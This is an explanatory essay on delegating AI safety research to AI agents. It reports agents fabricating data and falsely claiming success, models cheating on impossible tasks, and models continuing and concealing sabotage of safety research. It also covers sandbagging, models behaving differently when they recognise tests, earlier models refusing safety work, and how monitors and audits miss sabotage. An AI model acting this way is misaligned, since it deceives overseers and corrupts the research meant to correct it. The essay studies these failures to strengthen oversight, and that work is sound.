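Agents sometimes invent data, especially when they can't finish a task honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 such tasks each. It found explicit misconduct in 16 percent of the 231 runs, and either misconduct or unsound work in 34 percent. When the data were missing, all seven models made some up, though they didn't always hide it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a sensor file with only column headings, reported loading 2,400 rows, and wrote a maintenance schedule based on them.

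Yang and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt models into misconduct, so these rates don't measure how often agents invent data in ordinary research. When the researchers removed the pressure to complete the task from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 percent. The models made up data just as often, but they were much more likely to admit it.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes tests by Luo and colleagues on two automated research systems. They found selective use of favourable benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused measures, and results picked after the fact. Readers of a finished paper are unlikely to notice most of these problems, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them. An agent's own account isn't a safe substitute for these records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an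 experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and none of the claims held up.

### The case for delegating safety research

Some safety researchers want to hand more of their work to agents despite these failures. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued for this in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The central argument is that AI companies will automate capability research anyway, so safety research will fall further behind if it continues to depend on a small number of human researchers.

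Wen and colleagues add that there are already far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Researchers who work on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer ones, which need human judgement more. Agents are also cheap. In the August study, running one cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

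These savings are real only if checking an agent's work takes much less effort than doing the research. Wen and colleagues find that checking has taken much less effort so far, because they can still understand the agents' methods. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results.

Another objection is that automation may help capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues worry about this themselves, because feedback on capabilities is usually easier to get. Half an hour of training was enough to test a fix for sycophancy in a small model, but a fault that appears only after days of autonomous work would take far longer to study. Delegation might therefore not close the gap between safety and capabilities. It would probably still leave safety research better off than if people did all of it, unless unreliable results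 gave companies false confidence in their models.

### Success that a program can measure

In both Anthropic studies, people had decided how to measure success before the agents started. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. In the August study, the agents worked on failures that other researchers had already defined and built tests for. Those researchers had already done some of the hardest work, such as deciding what counts as deception.

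In the hypothetical deception study, an agent could probably train the model to pass with a rate well below 2 percent. But the model's score wouldn't show whether the 1,000 conversations resembled real use. People would have to judge that, and when a question is this hard to check, they may approve an agent's errors without noticing them.

Some failures are also too rare for agents to work on in this way. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A test with 1,000 conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no examples, in which case the model would appear safe. Other failures may be too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict such failures, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test.

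Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision could itself help with research that no program can score. If a strong model could learn reliably from a weak supervisor, people could use their own imperfect judgements to train agents for such research. The methods from April aren't ready for this. They worked on small models that chose between two answers, and the one method the researchers tried at production scale made no clear difference.

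## Why might errors in AI-produced research fail to cancel out?

Averaging several studies usually gives a more accurate result than a single study, because some estimates are too high and others too low. This works only if the studies' errors are largely unrelated. Suppose ten copies of the agent in the invented deception study each wrote 1,000 new conversations, and all ten discarded the same kind of conversation as malformed. If the model deceived users unusually often in those conversations, the average would settle near 1.6 percent when the true rate was 2.7 percent. The nine extra studies would make the result look more certain, but they wouldn't correct the error because they all share it.

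Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that errors like this could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI.

### An argument that doesn't depend on sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to make the next generation safe. Someone then combines the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new model is to be safe to use. If the estimated risk is low, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the agents are secretly working against the developer, and argue that honest agents could still produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

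The argument starts from a distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people can do some of them reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The problem comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Safety research has many of these because researchers can't put a model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

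Science often corrects poor judgement eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may discover the mistake only after deploying it. This part of the argument is much stronger for models that could do irreversible damage than for current ones, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge.

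An overall safety assessment can be wrong because individual studies contain unnoticed errors. It can also be wrong when every study is sound within its stated uncertainty, if whoever combines them treats them as more independent than they are. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a model safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of passing each paper's test, that a safe model always passes, and that the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before the tests. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous model would pass every test. After ten passes, the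 probability that the model is dangerous is then about 9 percent, and ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

People make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues offer five reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is facing a test.
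- Agents with the same weights, training data and training process are likely to share errors.
- Agents can produce so many studies that it becomes difficult to trace how the studies depend on one another.
- Methods for controlling very capable models may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The last reason is speculative, and the evidence for the others is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 percent of the time. But the testers caught these failures, so they are better evidence that agents make errors than that the errors escape review. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the first reason in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They had a model rewrite papers in response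 to AI reviews, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points although the rewriting was meant to be cosmetic. There is much more evidence for shared errors, which researchers can measure directly.

### What agreement is worth

The correlation between two reviewers' errors, ρ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. If n judgements have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth only

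effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With ρ = 0.3, ten judgements are worth 10/3.7, or 2.7. A hundred are worth just under 3.3, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.33.

The formula describes the precision of an average, but someone relying on a safety finding may care more about how often every reviewer misses the same flaw. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But suppose instead that 20 percent of flaws are invisible to every reviewer and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5 percent of the rest. Each still misses 30 percent overall (20 + 0.125 × 80), but all three now miss the same flaw about 20.2 percent of the time.

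| Reviewers | Flaws all miss, independent misses | Flaws all miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

A second reviewer helps noticeably even with the blind spot, but after that more reviewers barely help.

The correlation between any two reviewers in this example is 0.58, so by the formula, three of them are worth 1.4 independent reviewers. But with the same miss rate and correlation, the share of flaws that all three miss could be anywhere from 12.5 to 21.3 percent, depending on how their errors overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests it on 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. No vote among these models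 could have been right on those 17 problems. Failing the same problem is less dangerous than giving the same wrong answer, though, because different wrong answers would at least alert someone that something was wrong.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one set of questions, answered by 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Some agreement above chance is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would converge on those too. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than inaccurate ones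 did, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Agreement between models rose with capability, even after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This adjustment was needed because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. The study also found that, after adjusting for accuracy, AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. In weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Wen and colleagues gave to Claude, the strong model learned less from a weak teacher whose mistakes resembled its own.

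The errors of newer models also overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, about the same as in the blind-spot example.

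In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their combined judgments were only as informative as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for nine independent judges of similar accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

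Errors cancel out even less among copies of one model. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their combined forecasts were no more accurate than a single agent's. This is relevant to safety research because Anthropic ran several copies of one Claude model at a time in its studies of automated researchers.

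The overlap between models' errors can depend heavily on the task. In Kohli's test, Claude's and Gemini's errors were the most correlated of any pair, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between versions of Claude and Gemini. That result comes from 62 tasks, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which is still well below Kohli's figure. None of these studies measured errors in judging safety research, so their figures are at best a rough guide to how correlated those errors would be.

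### Reviews that repeat one another

Peer review is a more direct test, since reviewers are supposed to find problems that others have missed. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev had a model list the separate problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems, another raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is 17 percent.

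At ICLR, average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. The number of problems per review hardly changed, but a third review added 5.46 new problems in 2027, compared with 6.12 the year before. Three reviews together raised 19.0 different problems on average, down from 19.9, so the practical loss was proportionally smaller than the rise in overlap.

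AI use seems to explain part of the increase. Gusev compared reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers couldn't affect the result. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Similar wording could make two criticisms easier to match, so Gusev also had a model rewrite human reviews while keeping their content. This raised overlap by at most 0.9 percentage points.

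Another possibility was that the detector picks out people who make common criticisms, whether or not they use AI. Gusev tested this on reviews from before ChatGPT by treating the 45 percent with the highest detector scores as if they were AI-written. These reviews overlapped about as much as the others, or less. The main result also held with a second detector and with three other models used to match problems.

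These checks support a link between AI-written reviews and repeated criticisms, but they don't show that AI caused all of the increase. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Some of these reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, and the detector also flags some human reviews that a model has only polished. ICLR changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which may have led reviewers to focus on the same major problems. The number of papers in the sample also roughly doubled, and an influx of weak papers with obvious flaws would raise overlap even if every reviewer worked alone. Finally, models matched the problems across reviews and people didn't check the matches, so the models could have made the same errors.

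### People share biases too

Human researchers' errors may also fail to cancel out, because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and share many assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues list the shared biases of human reviewers as one source of correlated error. The question is whether replacing people with AI makes the problem worse.

Kohli's comparison suggests that people's errors are more independent than those of AI models. He estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on his tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models. But he treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If most people shared a bias, it would count as correct instead of as a shared error, so the comparison makes people look more independent than they are. People can share a blind spot, as nearly all the human reviewers did in the machine-learning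 experiment with a planted flaw.

This objection applies less to the evidence from reviews, which doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for two human reviewers. Human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms, which made any two less likely to match, but that difference is too small to explain a sevenfold gap. Criticisms from an AI and a human reviewer matched about 5 percent of the time. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, while replacing all three would reduce it a lot.

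### Mixing developers

Many people hope to avoid shared errors by using models from several developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two reviewers each accept a fraction p of false claims, the fraction they both accept is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

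Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When the researchers read the judgements another way, that share rose slightly.

Mixing strong and weak models produces more varied errors than mixing models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. They compared several panels of models on RewardBench, a general test of how well models judge replies, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety.

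| Panel | Judges | Effective number (RewardBench) | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six leading and five open models | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three leading models did better than the mixed panel even though they were equivalent to far fewer independent judges. On the safety test, where their accuracy advantage was much smaller, the mixed panel did best, but it beat the trio by only about ten of 300 comparisons, which could be chance. Still, variety plausibly matters more on tasks where no model is very accurate, and difficult safety judgements are probably like this.

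### Relying on one strong reviewer

If several weak reviewers share most of their errors, it may be better to use the best one alone. In Kohli's results, the most accurate single model beat the panel of nine on two of the three main tasks and tied with it on the third. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

But Kohli could identify the best model only because he had the answers. A new safety question may have no known answer, and the model that does best on old questions may not do best on the new one. In Kohli's test, the panel was right 91 percent of the time when all nine models agreed and 63 percent when they didn't. So a second or third reviewer can be useful even if the vote is no more accurate than a single reviewer, because people can look more closely where the reviewers disagree.

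Disagreement can't expose an error that every reviewer makes. As a partial remedy, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two models about both a claim and its opposite, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check finds nothing. In their tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the check could prove this for no more than 11 percent.

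For overall safety assessments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumptions, which provenance records could make easier. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine properly. Another approach, often called scalable oversight, breaks a difficult judgement into parts that people can check, for instance by having two agents debate it. Existing versions lack a good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing new versions on research projects whose outcomes are known but which are too recent to be in the agents' training data.

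## Could an AI system sabotage safety research unnoticed?

A capable enough AI system could probably sabotage safety research unnoticed if it tried to. There is some evidence that current models don't, but it comes mostly from tests that the models can recognise as tests.

Research sabotage means deliberately making research reach a wrong or useless result while it appears sound. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more narrowly, as a deliberate action that makes an experiment's main result incorrect. The definition excludes messy work, mistakes that the researcher fixed in time, and reasonable errors that leave the main conclusion unchanged.

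Sabotage is meant to damage research, unlike the unintended errors that several models may share. It also differs from gaming a score, where the agent is after the score and any damage to the research is a side effect. For example, the UK AI Security Institute once gave a model a cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This was an extreme form of cheating, but the model was trying to pass the test, not to mislead the institute about AI safety.

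Honest error, gaming and sabotage can be hard to tell apart. In the invented deception study, an agent discarded 60 conversations as malformed, and a model passed that should have failed. Discarding them was an honest error if the agent believed they were malformed, gaming if it wanted a reward for tidy data, and sabotage if it wanted the model to pass. The finished report could be the same in each case. A reviewer who noticed the missing conversations could correct the result, but would need other evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning, to work out why the agent discarded them.

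### Why safety research would be a target

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the main worry, which is that an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company could undermine work on safety, security or alignment and so make both current and future models more dangerous.

Suppose a model has a goal that its developer would train away if the developer knew about it. The developer would find out through safety research, so a false result could clear the model for use. It could also clear the model's successor, which the model may be helping to train and test. Developers would often notice sabotaged capability research because the resulting product would work badly, but they might not notice a false safety finding until the model did something harmful.

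A model might also need to change very little to sabotage a study. In the deception study, one small exclusion turned a fail into a pass. But most safety studies don't decide a release by themselves, and a model would have to know which ones mattered.

This scenario assumes that a model has lasting goals, which is far from established for current systems. But a model could also object to one particular project without having any long-term plan. Some earlier models often refused to help with safety research when UK AISI tested them. A refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because it is visible, but it shows that models sometimes resist this kind of work.

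### The UK institute's tests

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research. They also varied whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation, since a model might behave differently when helping to change or replace itself.

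The first test gave models a chance to sabotage research without suggesting that they do so. AI graders searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed what they flagged. According to UK AISI's blog post of the same title, none of the four models sabotaged the research, and the reviewers attributed every flagged case to a grading error. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused a task.

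All four models sometimes completed only part of a task. The tasks may just have been difficult, but a model secretly withholding effort would produce the same result, and a transcript may not show which happened.

In the second test, the researchers examined what a model does when sabotage is already under way. They had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, cut it off at various points, and presented it to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. The tested model could report and correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

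Mythos Preview was also much more likely than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 to hide what it was doing. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on with it, its private reasoning and its account to the user disagreed in 65 percent of cases, compared with between 5 and 8 percent for the other two models. UK AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

The 7 percent covers only cases where someone or something else had already started the sabotage, so it doesn't estimate how often Mythos Preview would sabotage real research. A model could inherit sabotaged work at a company where one model takes over a project from another. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but UK AISI says this relationship is unclear.

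UK AISI does not appear to have repeated these tests on newer models. In the closest later work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, covertly tampered with their work to influence what happened later. These are case studies of failures, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Shenoy and colleagues also cite evidence from OpenAI that some models have covertly underperformed.

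### When a model knows it is being tested

The finding of no unprompted sabotage would be more reassuring if the models had believed the research was real. When asked, all four could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. That doesn't mean they were thinking about it during the task, but Kirk and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of a test unusually often without being asked. Opus 4.7 was also the only model that never continued sabotage, which could reflect better values or a greater awareness of being watched. In Opus 4.7's favour, none of the models often noticed that the earlier steps weren't their own.

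As a rough calculation, suppose a model would sabotage one in ten safety projects that it took to be real, but recognised nine in ten test scenarios as tests and behaved well in those. It would sabotage about 1 percent of the scenarios. If the researchers ran each of the 297 scenarios once, they would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing no sabotage, so the test would probably expose the model. If the model recognised 99 scenarios in 100, that chance would rise to about 74 percent, and if it recognised all of them, no number of runs would expose it.

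Newer models seem to be more aware of tests. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they had treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

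A model that thinks nothing is real may behave better or worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

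Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appeared to think it was in a simulation. That seems right. If a model sabotages research in a test, its developer has good reason to worry, but good behaviour is less informative because the model may only have recognised the test.

### What the developers conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether a model could use its access inside a company to make later catastrophes more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the report, lists eight ways this could happen, two of which concern safety research. A model could hold back effort across a lot of safety work, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, or it could undermine particular projects. Anthropic had already included both in its April report on Mythos Preview.

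In August Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic gave the same reason when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. So the higher rating reflects greater uncertainty about how the models behave in general, not a discovery that one of them had sabotaged research.

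Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, the lack of evidence for serious hidden misbehaviour is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how likely the company was to detect it. If its monitoring had a 90 percent chance of exposing a saboteur, finding nothing would cut the odds that a model was a saboteur to a tenth of their previous value. With a 20 percent chance, the odds would fall by only a fifth. Anthropic says it could be wrong in several ways, including that its models may be better at acting covertly or more aware of being tested than it believes.

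For most kinds of harm, the report also argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Even a monitor that catches only one attempt in five has an 89 percent chance of catching at least one of ten, if its misses are independent. But Anthropic does not apply this argument to diffuse sandbagging, where there may be no distinct attempt to catch. It argues instead that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that it might still detect it. That is a reasonable view of current models, which people still supervise closely, but it will become harder to defend as agents take over more of the safety work.

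Outside scrutiny of this argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could examine the reasoning but not the transcripts and monitoring data behind it.

OpenAI similarly cautions in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The correction adds that readers should also consider the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

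### Looking for something rare

If tests can't rule out sabotage in advance, auditing the finished research may not catch it either. In November 2026, Shenoy and colleagues reported that auditors with full research transcripts did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety projects from sound ones.

Even a much better audit would struggle if sabotage were rare. Suppose a company audits 10,000 projects, of which 1 percent are sabotaged. The audit catches half of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flags three in ten of the sound ones. It will flag 50 of the 100 sabotaged projects and 2,970 of the 9,900 sound ones, so the share of flags that are right is

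50 / (50 + 2,970) = 1.7%

Investigators would have to examine about 60 flagged projects for each case of sabotage they found. The audit would miss the other 50 sabotaged projects, which would be among the 6,980 that passed. Passing the audit would therefore lower the chance that a project was sabotaged only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent.

The false alarms do most of the damage, as the following variations show. All of them assume that 1 percent of projects are sabotaged.

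| Sabotaged projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Sabotage among projects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 30% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50.3% | 0.5% |

If one project in 100 is sabotaged, an audit that caught every sabotaged project but also flagged three in ten sound ones would be wrong about 97 percent of the projects it flagged. At the same rate of sabotage, an audit that caught half of the sabotaged projects could wrongly flag only about one sound project in 200 if half of its flags were to be right. Repeating an audit on the projects it flagged wouldn't help much. If the audit caught half of the sabotage and flagged three in ten sound projects each time, only 2.7 percent of the projects flagged twice would be sabotaged, even if the errors in the two rounds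 were unrelated, and three quarters of the sabotage would be missed.

Nobody knows the true rate of sabotage, and for current models it may be zero. If it were 10 percent, about 16 percent of the first audit's flags would be correct, which might justify investigating them, but sabotage that common would be a more serious problem for the company than the audit's false flags.

Reviewing finished work is more useful if reviewers look for serious flaws without trying to establish motive. Flaws are much more common than sabotage. If 20 percent of projects had a serious flaw and the audit had the same error rates for flaws as for sabotage, 29 percent of the projects it flagged would have one. Correcting a flaw also undoes the harm to that project, whether or not anyone intended it. However, reviewers would still miss half of the flaws, and a saboteur would have good reason to choose the kind they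 miss.

Companies could therefore save their most expensive checks for the few results that a release decision depends on. People could repeat the experiments behind those results, starting from the original question and without reusing the first agent's code or data. A different AI model could do some of this more cheaply, although it might make the same errors. Another copy of the original model might have the same reason to cheat. Most of the agent's work would still be unchecked, so a company that later found the agent untrustworthy would also need a way to trace everything the agent had worked on.

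## Are people losing the understanding they need to check the work?

Checking an agent's result by independently repeating an important experiment takes people with the skill and time to do it. There is good evidence that human review isn't keeping up with what AI systems produce, but much weaker evidence that experienced researchers are losing their skills.

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing agents' work for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it depends on expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The quantity that matters most to them is the oversight gap:

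oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

The gap can grow even if nobody becomes less capable. Suppose a team has 25 hours a week for review and each experiment takes an hour to check. If the team runs 20 experiments a week, it can check them all. If agents raise the number to 100, the team will leave 75 unchecked, and a tool that halves the checking time will still leave 50. A company may also leave some of its capacity unused, because checking costs money and delays results.

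People can become less able to check the work because they lose the skill to do a task, lose familiarity with a particular codebase or experiment, or have too much to read. These problems need different remedies. Training can restore a skill, for example, but it doesn't give reviewers more time to read.

### Skill

The best evidence on skill comes from a randomised trial in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

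The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because anyone who checks an agent's code needs to find the errors in it.

Scores in the AI group varied a lot with how people used the chatbot.

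| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
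| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who asked the AI for explanations or about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so these twelve may have been more eager to learn to begin with.

The trial shows that people can fail to learn something new when AI does the work, but not that they forget what they already know. Someone who has debugged training runs for ten years may lose little in a year of delegating, so the result is more worrying for junior researchers. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because agents demand less thought from the user, but they didn't test agents.

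Strong programmers may be less affected. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among users who appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. AI companies hire many such people. One explanation is that competitions that ban AI screen out people who let it replace practice. If so, a company that judged applicants on AI-assisted work would no longer screen those people out.

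Anthropic's staff were already worried about this in August 2025, when the company surveyed 132 of them. It published the results that December. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported gains in productivity, but also concerns about fading skills and less collaboration. A summary of the survey, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, describes a "supervision paradox", in which supervising AI well takes technical skills that people may lose by relying on it. The survey recorded staff's concerns but did not test whether their skills had declined.

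Such a test is becoming harder to run because people are reluctant to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people told to work without it used it anyway. The same reluctance undermined METR's second productivity trial, as Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More broadly, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale, and that caution seems right.

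### Familiarity

A researcher who is able to write an evaluation can still not know how a particular one works because an agent wrote it. The evidence for this loss of understanding is mostly personal accounts. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months and another who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects similar remarks from OpenAI. Researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. These few remarks can't show how common this is, but they come from people who do the work.

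Colleagues may also know less about one another's experiments. An Anthropic employee observed that asking a co-worker for help with a script used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude doesn't. The quieter support channels at OpenAI suggest the same is happening there. If a colleague helps to fix a failed run, at least two people know what went wrong, but perhaps nobody does if an agent fixes it.

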